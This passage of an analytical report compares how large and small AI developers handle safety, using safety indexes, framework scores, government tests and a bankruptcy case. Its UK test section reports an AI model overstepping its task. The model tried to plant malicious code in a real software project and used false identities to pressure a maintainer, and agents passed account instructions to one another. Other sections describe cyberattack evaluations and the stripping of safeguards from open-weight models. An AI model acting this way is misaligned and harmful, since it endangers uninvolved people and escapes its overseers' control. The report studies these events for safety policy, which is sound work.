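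That purpose is a reason to collect at least some information from small developers, but the law requires risk assessments only from large ones. The state would have to notice a growing danger from incident reports, though small developers face no fine for withholding them, and nobody has to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

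## How large and small AI developers have behaved so far

American state laws require little information from small AI developers, so most comparisons with large ones come from outside reviews. One of the broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Up to 3 June, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

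| Developer | Founded | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | C− | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | D− | No |
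| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have much less revenue than the other six developers, if xAI's revenue includes that of its owner, SpaceX. Their scores average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six. Three developers picked at random from the nine would rank this low only about 5% of the time. But all three are also based outside the United States and publish their models' parameters, so size, country or openness could explain their lower scores.

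Wealth doesn't guarantee a good score. xAI trained one of the largest models of 2025, yet the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai and scored about the same. Headcount is no better a guide, since Anthropic and OpenAI employ far fewer people than Google, Meta or Alibaba. The four developers that belong to larger groups average 1.21 and the five specialists average 1.32, which fits RAND's finding that the size of the owner has little effect on a work site's safety.

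Age could matter more than size. The three developers founded in 2023 took the last three places, perhaps because they were inexperienced, but Anthropic is only two years older and came first.

### Disclosure and safety

The five developers that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor safety and that it cannot check what companies tell it.

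The grades for current harms depend less on what companies disclose, because they draw on standard safety tests and publicly reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta here, and the gap between the three small developers and the rest shrinks from about 1.1 points to 0.7. Part of the large developers' lead therefore probably comes from publishing more.

Mistral objected that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, because no developer can prevent this once the parameters are public. But a developer of open-weight models can still publish a safety plan or protect whistleblowers, and Mistral got an F for both safety frameworks and governance.

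The large developers have not done all the safety work their extra money could pay for. The experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among the largest developers, have also weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The race models predict this kind of retreat.

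### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies but looked only at their published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers scored twelve plans against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

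Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) again scored highest. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), and xAI and the chip company NVIDIA (16% each). Magic, a small American start-up, scored 11%, just above the large South Korean internet company Naver with 10%. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, was last with 8%.

SaferAI helped write G42's plan, so G42's result is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison also leaves out companies with no plan. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had promised to publish one after a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not. Most of the six are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so leaving them out makes small developers look better.

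A company that copied the best parts of every existing plan would score 51%, almost three times the median. Copying costs little, so lack of money does not explain why rich companies score so low. These scores also do not test the argument that large developers can afford more safety work, because even a start-up can afford to write an excellent plan, though it may have nobody to carry it out.

Large companies can also break their promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its plan. An earlier draft of the plan set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

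The ranking also depends on what the reviewers count. Meta ranked above Google DeepMind on written commitments, but the Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Government tests rely less on a company's claims about itself. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, far below the $500 million at which the main duties in American state laws begin, although its market value in July was $65 billion.

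GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results on the model's hacking ability or safeguards.

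The model did better against attackers who hide instructions in emails or documents to take over an AI agent. None of the publicly available attacks worked on it, and it withstood more custom-made attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than closed American models. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese developers of open-weight models with modest revenue, so something else must explain the differences between them.

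In July, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. When they asked it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

That result does not settle whether Kimi K3 is safer than the American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal therefore has to choose between a weaker model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse. In addition, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its safeguards in place, and a criminal could remove them.

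Governments have also studied small foreign developers much less. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute, whose published work covered only American systems until 2026, according to Just Security.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a start-up that lets people chat with invented characters, is the clearest case so far of an AI company with too little money to meet the claims against it. Several families sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its product (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). Investors once valued the company at a billion dollars, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company partly blames "potential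 litigation related liabilities" for its shortage of cash.

One family had settled through mediation, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally halts other lawsuits and leaves the plaintiffs to share what remains with other creditors. Character.AI listed more than 200 interested parties. In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform. A court still had to approve the sale, so it was too early to know how much, if anything, the remaining families would get.

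State attorneys general also told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and the privacy of users' chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that their notice preserved their right to object later but was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. If the buyer keeps the service running without fixing its problems, the danger will remain under the new owner.

Large companies face similar accusations. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, though some of the claims against Google arise from its ties to Character.AI. The Future of Life Institute also notes a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. That is nearly twelve times the bid for Character.AI's platform, but Meta can pay it and stay in business. The comparison is good evidence that small developers may be unable to pay for harm, but weak evidence that they take less care.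 Character.AI also offered a riskier product than most, since teenagers can become attached to a chatbot that plays a friend or lover.

### The UK test incident

In July 2026 Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, the developer with the best overall safety score, attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked several models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 instead tried to put malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

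The institute found that in ten of 122 attempts at the task, a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their combined 44 attempts.

Those numbers make Mythos 5 look much worse than the others, but the attempts were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found the instructions and used them. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other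 companies' models behaved similarly.

The institute shares the blame. It gave the models internet access, switched off filters that normally block hacking, and set up some attempts so that the task falsely appeared impossible without breaking the rules. Nobody monitored the attempts as they ran. The institute's security team noticed only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and then stopped every attempt within about an hour.

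The incident counts against the idea that a leading developer's safety work makes its models well behaved. But the public knows about it only because a government institute tested Mythos 5 repeatedly, read the records and published what it found. Anthropic then published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If a start-up's model did the same thing overnight on the company's own computers, quite possibly nobody would find out.

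### Holding back a dangerous model

Anthropic had shown more caution in April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 per attempt. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their systems. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

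A smaller company might not have been able to wait. If a developer that sells $1 billion a month lost a fifth of its sales over a two-month delay, it would lose $400 million but could keep selling its older models. A start-up that had $60 million left after training its only model, and spent $30 million a month, would run out of money by the end of the delay.

Competitive pressure probably matters as much as size. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic could delay release with little risk that a rival would overtake it. A large company in second place might have released the model, while a start-up with patient investors and no customers to satisfy might have held it back for longer. Restricting a model also advertises how powerful it is, which may have offset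 some of what Anthropic lost by delaying.

An open-weight developer has a harder choice, because it cannot limit a model's published parameters to people it trusts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters within eleven days. It could have kept them private and sold access, but free downloads are a large part of such models' appeal.

No small developer is known to have faced the same decision. On a test of building attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Both companies chose to release models at that level of ability. The main difference is that users cannot download Opus 4.6 and strip out its safeguards, as they can with GLM-5.2.

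### What a fair comparison would need

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the models. Suppose a large developer has 500 million users and 50 serious incidents a year, while a small one has 5 million users and 3 incidents. The small developer's rate is six times as high, at 0.6 per million users compared with 0.1. But three incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, and the small developer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about the same as the large one's to 17 times as high.

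No one knows how many people use open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could report how many requests they handle, but those counts would leave out people who run the models on their own computers.

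Comparisons of incident rates should also adjust for how thoroughly each developer looks for incidents. If the large developer finds half of its serious incidents and the small one finds a tenth, the true rates in the example are 0.2 and 6 per million, a thirtyfold difference. Auditors could estimate these shares by reading a random sample of anonymized user conversations from each developer and checking how many problems the developer had missed.

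A small developer may also have a clean record only because its model cannot do much damage. Testers could control for this by comparing models of similar ability, such as GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and reporting how often each helps with a dangerous task. They would need to test each model as released and again after an expert has tried to remove its safeguards.

For the UK test, unlike most incident reports, we know how many attempts each model made. A better version would give every model the same solvable task on a network cut off from the internet, with no way for one attempt to influence another. It would also need far more attempts. Even if the 44 attempts without an incident had been independent, they would be consistent with a true attack rate as high as 7%, which would be alarming from a developer of any size.
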